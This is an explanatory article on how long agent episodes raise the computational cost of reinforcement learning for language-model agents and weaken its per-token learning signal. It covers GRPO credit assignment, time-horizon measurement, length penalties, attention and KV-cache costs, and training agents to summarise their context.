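# How longer tasks change the cost and the learning signal of reinforcement learning for AI agents

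## What an episode is and what it means for one to be long

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those networks have learned to predict text. In the simplest case, the model writes one answer to a question, such as a maths problem, and a program checks it. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are language models that use tools. An agent runs commands, edits files or searches the web, receives the results and chooses its next action. Its task might be to find and fix the cause of a crash in a large program, and one attempt can take minutes or hours.

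The length of an attempt matters because training requires a large number of attempts. A long attempt uses more computation and takes longer to finish than a short one, but it may still yield only a single score at the end.

### The training loop

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion, such as "all the tests for this program pass." An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Engineers often call an episode a "rollout," and they call the record of what happened in it the "trajectory."

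An episode consists of turns. In each turn, the model receives the text so far and generates reasoning and an action, usually a call to a tool. The environment (the computer or website on which the agent acts) returns a response, which is added to the text for the next turn. Software called the harness passes messages between the model and the environment, runs the tools and enforces the limits. Chen and colleagues distinguish the model from the harness because the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. They also distinguish an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of contact between a user and an agent and may contain several episodes or none.

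At the end of the episode, a grader assigns a score. If this is the only score, it is called an outcome reward. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training program subtracts the model's usual score on that task to get the advantage, which determines whether the model should become more or less likely to act that way again. The program uses a batch of episodes to compute an update, which is one change to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

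### From one score to every token

The model's policy, π, describes its behaviour. In a situation s, meaning everything in the episode so far, the policy gives each possible action a the probability π(a | s). Training aims to raise J, the average score over episodes that the model generates with its current weights.

The training program cannot work out directly how the score would change if the weights changed, because the score comes from a test suite or a judge and not from a formula in the weights. It can work out how the probability of an episode would change. That probability is a product of two kinds of factor, the probabilities of the model's actions and those of the environment's responses, and only the model's actions depend on the weights. This leads to the policy gradient, here in the form that Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM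 Agents*, use:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ. The advantage Aₜ multiplies this term, so a positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. The sum runs over the actions of an episode, and E is the average over many episodes. Each action is a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The logarithm of an action's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the formula also holds when aₜ is a single token.

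That leaves the question of where the advantage comes from. One established method trains a critic, a model that predicts the final score from a point partway through an episode. Tan and colleagues object that a critic comparable in size to the agent's own model takes up a lot of memory, and that its predictions tend to be biased when episodes are long and rewards rare. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the critic by making several attempts at the same task and comparing them with one another. With m for the average score of the group, attempt i gets

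Aᵢ = Rᵢ − m

where Rᵢ is its own score. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Subtracting the average removes much of the noise without changing the direction in which the weights move over many groups. But if all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, although its episodes take as much compute to run as any others.

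The advantage Aᵢ carries an index for the attempt and none for the moment within it. In the policy gradient it therefore comes out of the sum, and episode i contributes

Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Every token that the model generated in the episode gets the same advantage. If an agent spends two hundred turns on the wrong files, then finds the bug on the next turn and repairs it, the update reinforces the wasted turns as strongly as the discovery, with an advantage of +0.75. In a failed episode, every token gets −0.25, including those of a correct diagnosis that came before a botched repair.

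The method is still right on average. An action that helps will appear more often in successes than in failures, and over enough episodes that difference outweighs the accidents, but the number of episodes needed may be large. Tan and colleagues call the uniform credit a fundamental limitation. The uniformity follows from the formula, but they are proposing a competing method, so their view of how serious it is should be treated with some caution. They also object that the average m describes the agent's chances at the start of the task and doesn't change as those chances do. For example, an agent that has just deleted the only copy of a file it needs may have no chance of success left, but the training program still compares everything it does afterwards with 0.25.

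### Four measures of length

A task or episode can be long in human working time, clock time, turns or tokens. It can be long by one of these measures but not by another, and this happens more often than casual use of the word "long" suggests.

Human working time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. It is the basis of the best-known measure of agents' abilities, the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

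p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon.

A time horizon of 16 hours therefore means that the curve predicts a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 16 hours, not that the agent runs for 16 hours. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explicitly rules out the second reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a piece of code in one go, and they look fewer things up. In a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

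The 50% success rate also doesn't apply evenly to every task. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is a problem for group-relative training, which gets no signal from a task when every attempt has the same result, though sixteen attempts would sometimes include a success or failure that six had missed.

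Human time is also hard to measure. METR's contractors come to each task with little context, so the estimates probably exceed what an expert who already knew the context would need. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the task times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. The same post estimates that if the task times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

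The same ratio between human completion times can mean different steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has since changed its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented a new round of evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new round adds tasks that take people far longer and still measures task length by human completion time.

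Clock time is the time between the start and end of an episode. It depends on how fast the hardware generates tokens and how long the tools take to run. A twenty-minute test suite takes twenty minutes whether a person or an agent starts it. Reports sometimes use both human hours and clock hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 46% in October for research tasks that take a human two to four hours. The same report also counts "agent workdays" of eight hours' continuous running, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These are clock hours, added up across agents. The figure had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, which is possible because most of the researchers had at least four agents working at once.

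An episode's length in turns is the number of times the agent interacts with its environment. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon similarly, as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and treat it as a property of the task and its environment. In practice, the number also depends on how the agent does the work. In *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, a talk with his co-founder at the training-environment company Theta Software, Garg (2026) gives the example of an analyst who must change the colours throughout a huge spreadsheet. This could take days by hand, but an agent can write one short script and finish in a few turns.

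Of the four measures, the number of tokens is the closest to the computation an episode uses, but it is also the least portable. A turn may be anything from a brief command to a log file of tens of thousands of tokens. Models also differ in how much they write. Garg's co-founder points out that knowing a task took one company's model 500,000 tokens does not establish how many another company's model will need.

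A task can also appear long on any of these scales only because it combines many short, independent tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could solve them in parallel. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. A long task also need not require a model that can take in a long text at once. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction because a harness can summarise or discard earlier material, which lets a model with a short context work through thousands of steps, though it may lose important information.

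### A running example

The table uses invented round numbers to show how episode length affects cost. They do not describe any company's training run. The long episode takes 48 times as long as the short one and has 48 times as many turns and tokens. Each update uses 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 episodes.

| Invented example | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time per episode | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
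| Turns per episode | 40 | 1,920 |
| Tokens per episode | 100,000 | 4.8 million |
| Of these, generated by the model | 50,000 | 2.4 million |
| Tokens per update | 102 million | 4.9 billion |
| Running time per update, summed over episodes | 171 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Outcome rewards per update | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In both cases, a turn lasts 15 seconds on average and adds 2,500 tokens, half from the model and half from the environment. The table counts each token once, when it first appears, even though the model uses earlier tokens repeatedly as it continues. The table omits human working time because computing cost does not depend on it. If agents work several times faster than people, an eight-hour episode would correspond to a task of several human working days. Real tasks would not scale this evenly, because a longer one might have slower turns as well as more of them.

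Only the last row does not grow. The short episode has one score for 50,000 generated tokens, and the long episode has one for 2.4 million. Some versions of the training formula, including the one Tan and colleagues use, divide each episode's sum by its number of steps. The long episode then has the same total weight in the update as the short one, and each of its steps has a forty-eighth of the weight of a step in the short episode, but its steps still share one advantage.

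The factor of 48 is a baseline for judging which training costs grow in proportion to episode length, which grow faster, and which developers can avoid. Generating 48 times as many tokens takes at least 48 times as many generation steps. If a cost rises by more than a factor of 48, each token costs more in a long episode than in a short one. A method that keeps the increase below 48 avoids part of the cost of the full length.

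## How long training episodes have become, 2024 to 2026

Developers rarely publish the average length of their training episodes. They more often publish the maximum they allow, the longest episode they saw, or the length of a run in an evaluation or product demonstration. These numbers can differ greatly for the same model. For example, episodes with a one-hour cap could average five minutes.

### From single answers to million-token contexts

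Episodes first became long in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI did not disclose the length of its training episodes when it introduced o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during the training of R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model. A revision of R1 in May 2025 used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on a mathematics competition, compared with 12,000 for the original. These averages are from evaluation, not training, and each episode was still a single turn without tools.

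Search agents produce longer episodes because they read web pages as well as generating text. In the training of ASearcher, an open search agent from 2025, some episodes passed 40 tool calls and 150,000 tokens of model output. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work on making such training cheaper, describe search episodes of more than 256,000 tokens, although their full-length training baseline has a context of 128,000 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes up to 300 tool calls per prompt, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, but this figure describes the model in use rather than in training.

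For coding agents the range is wider. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling training episodes, reports that the context of software-engineering episodes is often tens of thousands of tokens long. In *Li²SAO* (October 2026), each coding episode stops after 300 turns or one hour, and the model has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the code editor Cursor, mentions long tasks on which an agent might make hundreds of tool calls. At the top of the range, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes "million-token agentic RL."

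The longest clock times reported are for runs outside training. In announcing its K3 model, Kimi (2026) reports a test that gave models up to 24 hours to speed up GPU programs, and a single 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip. At the other extreme, *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses "longer horizons" to describe an evaluation that stops agents after 6, 8 or 10 turns.

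| Date | System or study | Reported length | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, revised | 23,000 tokens | Evaluation average, mathematics |
| 2025 | ASearcher | Over 40 tool calls, over 150,000 output tokens | Longest training episodes |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 300 tool calls | Maximum in use |
| March 2026 | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Hundreds of tool calls | Description of long tasks |
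| May 2026 | *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* | 6, 8 or 10 turns | Evaluation caps |
| 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Over 256,000 tokens | Longest search episodes |
| 2026 | Yang and colleagues | 128,000 tokens | Training context |
| July 2026 | *WAR* | Tens of thousands of tokens | Description of software-engineering episodes |
| July 2026 | *Kimi K3* | 1 million tokens | Training context |
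| July 2026 | Kimi | 24 hours | Evaluation cap |
| July 2026 | Kimi | 48 hours | One demonstration run |
| October 2026 | *Li²SAO* | 300 turns, 1 hour, 128,000-token window | Training caps |

These rows support the claim that the upper end has risen, from training episodes of somewhat more than 150,000 output tokens in 2025 to a million-token training context in mid-2026. They don't give a growth rate, because an episode need not fill its context. None of them is a training average, so they are weak evidence about typical episodes, which may have grown much less. The *Li²SAO* experiments came three months after K3 and used a window about an eighth as large, on eight machines. The context a group trains with may depend as much on its hardware as on the year.

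The token counts differ in what they include. Yang and colleagues find that raw tool responses make up more than 70% of the tokens in search episodes. If that share held in an episode of 256,000 tokens, the model would have written fewer than 77,000 of them, about half as many as in ASearcher's longest episodes, even though ASearcher's published number is smaller.

An episode can also exceed the context window when the harness compresses earlier material, as in *Li²SAO*. At the running example's rate of 2,500 tokens and 15 seconds per turn, an agent would reach the one-hour limit after 240 turns and 600,000 tokens, nearly five context windows. Pretraining sequence length is another number that readers can mistake for episode length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lengthened its pretraining sequences from 4,000 tokens to a million, which prepares a model to read long contexts but does not show how long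 its reinforcement learning episodes were.

An episode can use many more tokens without taking longer if agents work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a system in which one agent divides a task among several others that run at the same time. The time a person needs for a task is also an unreliable guide to how long an agent will take. Kimi says that K3 spent about two hours on an astrophysics project that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, K3 was about 20 to 40 times faster, but the company chose the example and made the estimate.

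The eight-hour episode in the running example is therefore long even for 2026. It lasts eight times as long as *Li²SAO* allows, and its 4.8 million tokens would fill K3's training context almost five times.

### Why episodes lengthen during training

Reinforcement learning can itself make episodes longer. If the agent succeeds more often when it reads more pages or runs more tests, the updates make it more likely to keep working. Yang and colleagues report that tool use increased substantially during the training of search agents, and reproduce results for one of them, MiroThinker-v1.0-30B, in which more interactions were associated with better scores. *KLong* (2026), which trains an agent under time limits to reproduce machine-learning papers, also reports that the number of turns rose along with the score.

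The extra turns may not have caused the improvement just because the two rose together. The evaluation with 6 to 10 turns is a more direct test because it gives the same models different caps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved 45.9% of the tasks with 6 turns and 53.3% with 10. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, fell from 21.1% to 19.7% when it used a search method called LATS. The extra turns helped the stronger model, which suggests that the incentive to lengthen episodes may grow as agents improve.

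An episode's duration is not always proportional to its number of turns. On one *KLong* task, the agent used turns quickly while it read the paper and wrote code, then more slowly while it waited for experiments to run. An agent that learns to run more experiments could therefore take more time per episode without using many more turns.

Some of the lengthening may come from the usual version of GRPO, which divides each attempt's advantage by its length in tokens. If two failed attempts each have an advantage of −0.25, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, the short one gets −0.00025 per token and the long one −0.000025. The update therefore discourages each token of the long failure only a tenth as strongly. Among successes, the division favours short ones. Training therefore tends to make failures longer, and long failures cost the most. Cursor's developers removed the division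 from Composer 2's training because of this kind of length bias.

Developers also had to decide what to do with episodes that exceed the maximum length. Some leave them out of the update because they think it unfair to count a truncated attempt as a failure. But the agent then gets no penalty for exceeding the limit, and the Composer 2 report cites Du and colleagues' finding that output grew too quickly under this rule. Cursor includes these episodes in the update. They are rare because Composer 2 summarises its own work as it goes.

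The choice of tasks can also raise average episode length. Cursor selects harder tasks more often later in training, judging difficulty by the number of turns and thinking tokens in earlier attempts. This would raise the average even if the agent's behaviour on each task stayed the same, so a graph of episode length over a training run can reflect changes in both the agent and its tasks. Whatever the cause of the increase, a developer who extrapolates from the cost of the first updates will underestimate the cost of later ones.

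### Length penalties

Developers can push in the other direction by making length reduce the reward. Cursor wants Composer 2 to answer easy requests quickly and still work for a long time on hard ones, so it uses a penalty that rises ever more slowly:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the effort in an episode as a weighted combination of the number of turns, the number of tool calls, and the tokens spent on thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and the final message. The slope of the curve is (1 + kx)^(−q), which equals 1 at x = 0 and falls as x grows. The constants k and q set the curvature.

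If we take k = 1 and q = ½ for illustration, the penalty simplifies to 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the ninety-ninth add about 0.3. An unnecessary search is therefore penalized more in a task that needs only a few steps than in one that needs hundreds of tool calls. A penalty proportional to length would treat both searches the same, and a large enough one would teach the agent to abandon hard tasks. Cursor reports that its penalties led the model to efficient habits such as making several tool calls in parallel. Since x includes tool outputs, the agent also has a reason not to print an entire log file when it needs one line.

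Without the penalty, a group in which all sixteen attempts succeed would produce no update. The penalty gives the shorter successes positive advantages and the longer ones negative advantages. Suppose that eight of the attempts incur a penalty of 0.02 and eight a penalty of 0.04. Their scores are 0.98 and 0.96, so their advantages are +0.01 and −0.01. The usual GRPO formula would then divide these advantages by the standard deviation, also 0.01, giving +1 and −1. A trivial difference in length would carry about as much weight as the difference between success and failure in another group. Cursor's developers also leave out this division, because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

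When all sixteen attempts fail, the same arithmetic gives the highest score to the attempt that fails fastest, so the update rewards giving up early. A slowly rising penalty reduces this problem on long tasks but doesn't remove it unless the developer applies the penalty only to successes.

Moonshot uses a sharper limit. It gives each problem a token budget and assigns a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeds it, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Suppose success otherwise scores 1 and failure 0, and that 4 of 16 attempts reach a correct result, one of them over budget. The group average is then 0.125. The correct but overlong attempt has an advantage of −1.125, nine times that of an ordinary failure, while an attempt just inside the budget receives no length penalty. This gives the developer firm control over cost, but if the budget is too small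 for the problem, the agent learns to avoid the only approach that works.

Moonshot starts with the largest budget and reduces it in stages to produce models for lower levels of effort. Episodes should therefore get shorter during this part of training. Tim Rots's independent reimplementation of *Kimi K3* includes the same per-problem budgets, with three levels of effort in each of three domains. DeepSeek also trains separate V4 models for different levels of effort, each with its own length penalty and context window. Reporting a single episode length for such a model would hide the range its developer chose.

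### Closed laboratories and the cost of an episode

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally disclose the caps or average lengths of their training episodes, the number of attempts at each task, or the cost of an attempt. Their published results concern finished models, and none of these figures can be inferred from time horizons measured in human hours. When a reader of Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, asked how laboratories were managing the move from episodes of 10,000 tokens to more than a million, Lambert answered that he didn't know exactly what they were doing. Both figures are the reader's and are not evidence of what the laboratories do.

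Open developers often disclose how many episodes or environments they used but not how long the episodes were. NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million episodes to train Nemotron 3 Super. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes for K3, according to codepointer, but this total covers evaluation as well as training, and one episode can use more than one sandbox because a grader can work in a copy of the agent's. NVIDIA's episodes would total 120 billion tokens if they were all like the short one in the running example and 5.8 trillion if they were all like the long one, so the episode count alone leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of 48.

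Outsiders have had to guess what long training episodes cost. In 2025, an estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the computation for a long software engineering episode at $0.10 to $1. With 100 to 1,000 episodes per task, training on one hard task would cost $10 to $1,000. A reader replied that this total was too low by a factor of ten to a hundred, because training would take 100 updates with about 100 episodes in each, or about 10,000 episodes. At the same price per episode, that comes to $1,000 to $10,000.

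The reply probably assumes too many attempts per task, since an update normally draws on many tasks. Cursor never trains on the same Composer 2 prompt twice, so each prompt gets only one group of attempts. At Redwood's prices, a group of 16 would cost $1.60 to $16 per task. A developer with few good tasks might reuse each one many times, which would bring the cost per task closer to the reader's figure.

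Redwood's range for the price per episode looks less reliable. Kimi charges $15 per million tokens that K3 generates and $3 per million new tokens that it reads. At those rates, the short episode in the running example costs $0.90 and the long one $43.20, before any charge for rereading earlier text. List prices include a margin and are only a rough guide to what a developer pays to run its own model. But even at a third of the list price, the long episode would cost more than $14. Redwood's range fits episodes with tens of thousands of generated tokens, or perhaps a few hundred thousand on cheap hardware, but is too low for episodes with millions. At the full list price, one update with 1,024 episodes would cost about $920 in the short case and $44,000 in the long one.

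## Attention, memory and work beyond one context window

The long episode in the running example has 48 times as many tokens as the short one, but it can take far more than 48 times the computation. A standard language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so each token takes slightly more computation than the last. The earlier tokens also take up memory while the episode runs, which limits how many episodes a chip can handle at once.

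### Two parts of the computation

Processing a token takes about 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, and in many recent models they are a small share of the total. Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor built Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. It needs about 64 billion operations per token. This part of the computation is the same for every token, so its total grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

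The other part is attention. Each layer of the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then takes an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. It does this in several "heads" at once, each with its own query. With L layers, H heads, lists of d numbers and n tokens in the context, one new token takes about 4LHdn operations. Over an episode of N tokens, n rises from 1 to N and the sum comes to 2LHdN². With P for the number of active parameters, the whole episode takes about

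F = 2PN + 2LHdN²

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 3.3 billion active parameters and 48 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which use lists of 128 numbers. Attention takes more operations than the rest of the model once the context passes about 8,400 tokens. The running example reaches that length in its fourth turn. At 200,000 tokens, attention takes about 24 times as many operations as the rest.

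With 48 times as many tokens, the long episode needs 48², or 2,304, times the attention work of the short one. Compaction avoids most of this increase. If the harness replaces the context with a summary whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens, and we ignore the length of the summaries, the episode becomes 24 windows of 200,000 tokens. Each window is twice as long as the short episode and needs four times its attention work, so the total is 96 times that of the short episode. With a fixed window of C tokens, the attention work for an episode of N tokens grows as N × C instead of N², so doubling the episode's length only doubles the work.

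| Running example on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Short | Long, no compaction | Long, compaction at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention operations | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Other operations | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Attention, relative to short | 1 | 2,304 | 96 |
| Total, relative to short | 1 | 1,980 | 89 |
| Largest KV cache | 9.8 GB | 472 GB | 19.7 GB |

The middle column is a calculation only, because the model's context window is far shorter than 4.8 million tokens. The update repeats both parts of the computation and adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the ratios stay roughly the same.

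Real summaries take up part of the context window. The harness in *AgentGA* (2026), a paper on evolving code solutions with agents, compacts the context when it exceeds 200,000 tokens, with a target of 40,000. Each later window has room for only 160,000 new tokens, and the model must process the 40,000 retained ones again. With these settings, the long episode would need about 119 times the attention work of the short one.

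### The KV cache

A model could recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. Instead, the software that runs it stores them in the chip's memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × L × K × d × b × n

where the 2 is for keys and values, K is the number of key-value heads and b is the number of bytes per stored number. Several query heads can share one key-value head. Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 4 for its 32 query heads, which makes its cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 98,304 bytes per token.

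The model's weights take up about 61 GB. An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, which leaves about 80 GB for caches. That is enough for eight short episodes at their full length, or four long ones that have reached the compaction threshold. Without compaction, the cache of one long episode would eventually fill more than three H200s.

Cache size also affects speed. To generate one token, the chip must read the model's active weights and the episode's entire cache. It can read the weights once for a whole batch of episodes, but it must read each episode's cache separately. With compaction, the long episode's context averages about 100,000 tokens, which take up 9.8 GB of cache. An H200 reads at most 4.8 TB per second, so reading that cache takes about 2 milliseconds per generated token. Over 2.4 million generated tokens, the cache reads take 82 minutes at full reading speed, again 96 times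 the short episode's 51 seconds.

Yang and colleagues timed the training of a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, as they raised the context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Tool time grew roughly in proportion to episode length, but generation time grew faster because reading the cache came to dominate each generation step. At 128,000 tokens, running the episodes took more than 90% of each training step's time. Their agents searched the web, and tools may take a larger share of the time for agents that run slow test suites.

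Prefix caching keeps the cache between turns, so when a tool returns a result, the model has to process only the new text. Without it, the model would process 2.05 million tokens instead of 100,000 in the short episode, and 194 million instead of 4.8 million in the long episode with compaction. However, the cache occupies memory while the agent waits for a tool, and if the harness changes any earlier text, the model must recompute everything after the change.

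### Cheaper forms of attention

Several developers have changed the attention mechanism. In sparse attention, each token uses only some of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a small component scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is about 1% of a 200,000-token context. The computation needed for scoring still grows with the square of the context length, although each comparison takes much less than in full attention. The cache must still hold every token, because any of them might be selected later.

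Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size, which the layer updates at each token. The computation per token then stops growing, but the table cannot hold every detail of a long text. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers. Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) has one full-attention layer for every three linear ones, and the company reports up to 75% less cache and up to six times the generation speed at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and also uses sparse selection. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens its larger version needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

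These are the developers' own measurements, and reducing attention computation can lower model quality. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2, after finding that hybrids did worse on complex multi-step reasoning. The full-attention layers that remain in a hybrid also scale as before. If a quarter of the layers keep full attention, they do a quarter of the original attention work in both episodes, so they still do 2,304 times as much work in the long episode as in the short one. Reducing attention computation lets a developer use a longer window, but an episode can still exceed it.

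### Training through a summary

An agent can use compaction without having trained with it, but the results are unreliable. Li, Hou and colleagues tested this in *CompactionRL* (2026), whose method Z.ai used in training GLM-5.2. The test covered 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score without compaction from 47.3% to 52.5%, but lowered its score with compaction from 50.5% to 48.2%. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored higher with compaction than without it, both before and after such training.

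To train with compaction, the developer makes it part of the episode. The agent works until its context reaches a threshold, and the harness prompts it to summarise the work so far. The harness then builds a new context from the task, the summary and usually the last turn or two, and the agent continues. This can happen several times before the grader scores the final result. The training program then splits the episode into segments and pairs each one with the context the model had while generating it. Every token the model generated, including those in the summaries, gets the episode's advantage.

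The policy gradient from the first section still applies, because a summary is another action and the situation sₜ is whatever remains in the context afterwards. In the running example, the long episode has 24 windows and 23 summaries. At 1,000 tokens each, the summaries make up about 1% of the model's generated tokens. If the episode succeeds and has an advantage of +0.75, the update reinforces all 23 summaries, even one that left out an error message the agent then spent an hour finding again.

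Splitting an episode can also give its parts the wrong weight in training. If the training program averages over segments, a 1,000-token summary counts as much as 50,000 tokens of work, and an episode with more summaries counts more than one with fewer. Li and colleagues average over tokens instead. Without this change, their result for GLM-4.5-Air fell from 66.4% to 60.0%, about where the model had started. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains search agents, corrects for length across the whole episode and leaves a summary out of the loss when it reappears as input to the next segment.

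The distance to the reward also needs correcting. Li and colleagues use a critic, and their method shrinks the influence of a later result by a factor of γλ for each token in between. If the training program handles each segment separately, the final reward appears at the end of every segment, so a summary from the first hour seems to come just before success. They therefore multiply a segment's advantages by (γλ)^M, where M is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments. Without this correction, the score fell to 63.0%.

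Li and colleagues also reimplemented the method from *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compares whole episodes within a group and gives every segment the same advantage. Their reimplementation reached 61.8%. The comparison favours the critic, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Shao, Miao and colleagues argue in *FoldAct* (2025) that learning to summarise can also make training unstable. Unlike an ordinary action, which affects what the environment returns, a summary replaces what the agent can see. Each update changes how the model summarises, and therefore the contexts the agent will face in its next episodes. They compute the loss on summaries separately from the loss on other actions, train on only some of the segments, and report a 5.19-fold speedup.

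### Cursor's self-summaries

Cursor trains Composer with the simplest form of this method, which gives every token in the chain the final reward. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared this with summarizing from a carefully tuned prompt. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to keep, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation," and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens.

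Cursor compared prompted summaries with the ones Composer was trained to write, using hard software engineering tasks and compaction at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. At both thresholds, Composer's trained summaries halved what Cursor calls the error from compaction. If this means the loss in score that compaction causes, a loss of 4 points with the prompt would become 2 with training. The benchmark is Cursor's own, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

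In one example of good summarization, an early version of Composer spent 170 turns getting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of work to about 1,000. The summary recorded the simulator's unusual system-call numbers, the address where the program kept stopping and the fixes the agent had already made. It also noted that the game had not yet produced an image, and listed what to try next.

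### Folding the context at subtask boundaries

Compressing the context at a token threshold can interrupt the agent halfway through a line of reasoning. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that decides when to compress. It can call a "branch" tool to start a subtask, such as searching a codebase for one function, and a "return" tool when it has finished. The harness then replaces the branch's steps in the context with a short message containing the result. The text before the branch hasn't changed, so the software can roll the KV cache back to that point without recomputing the cache for that text.

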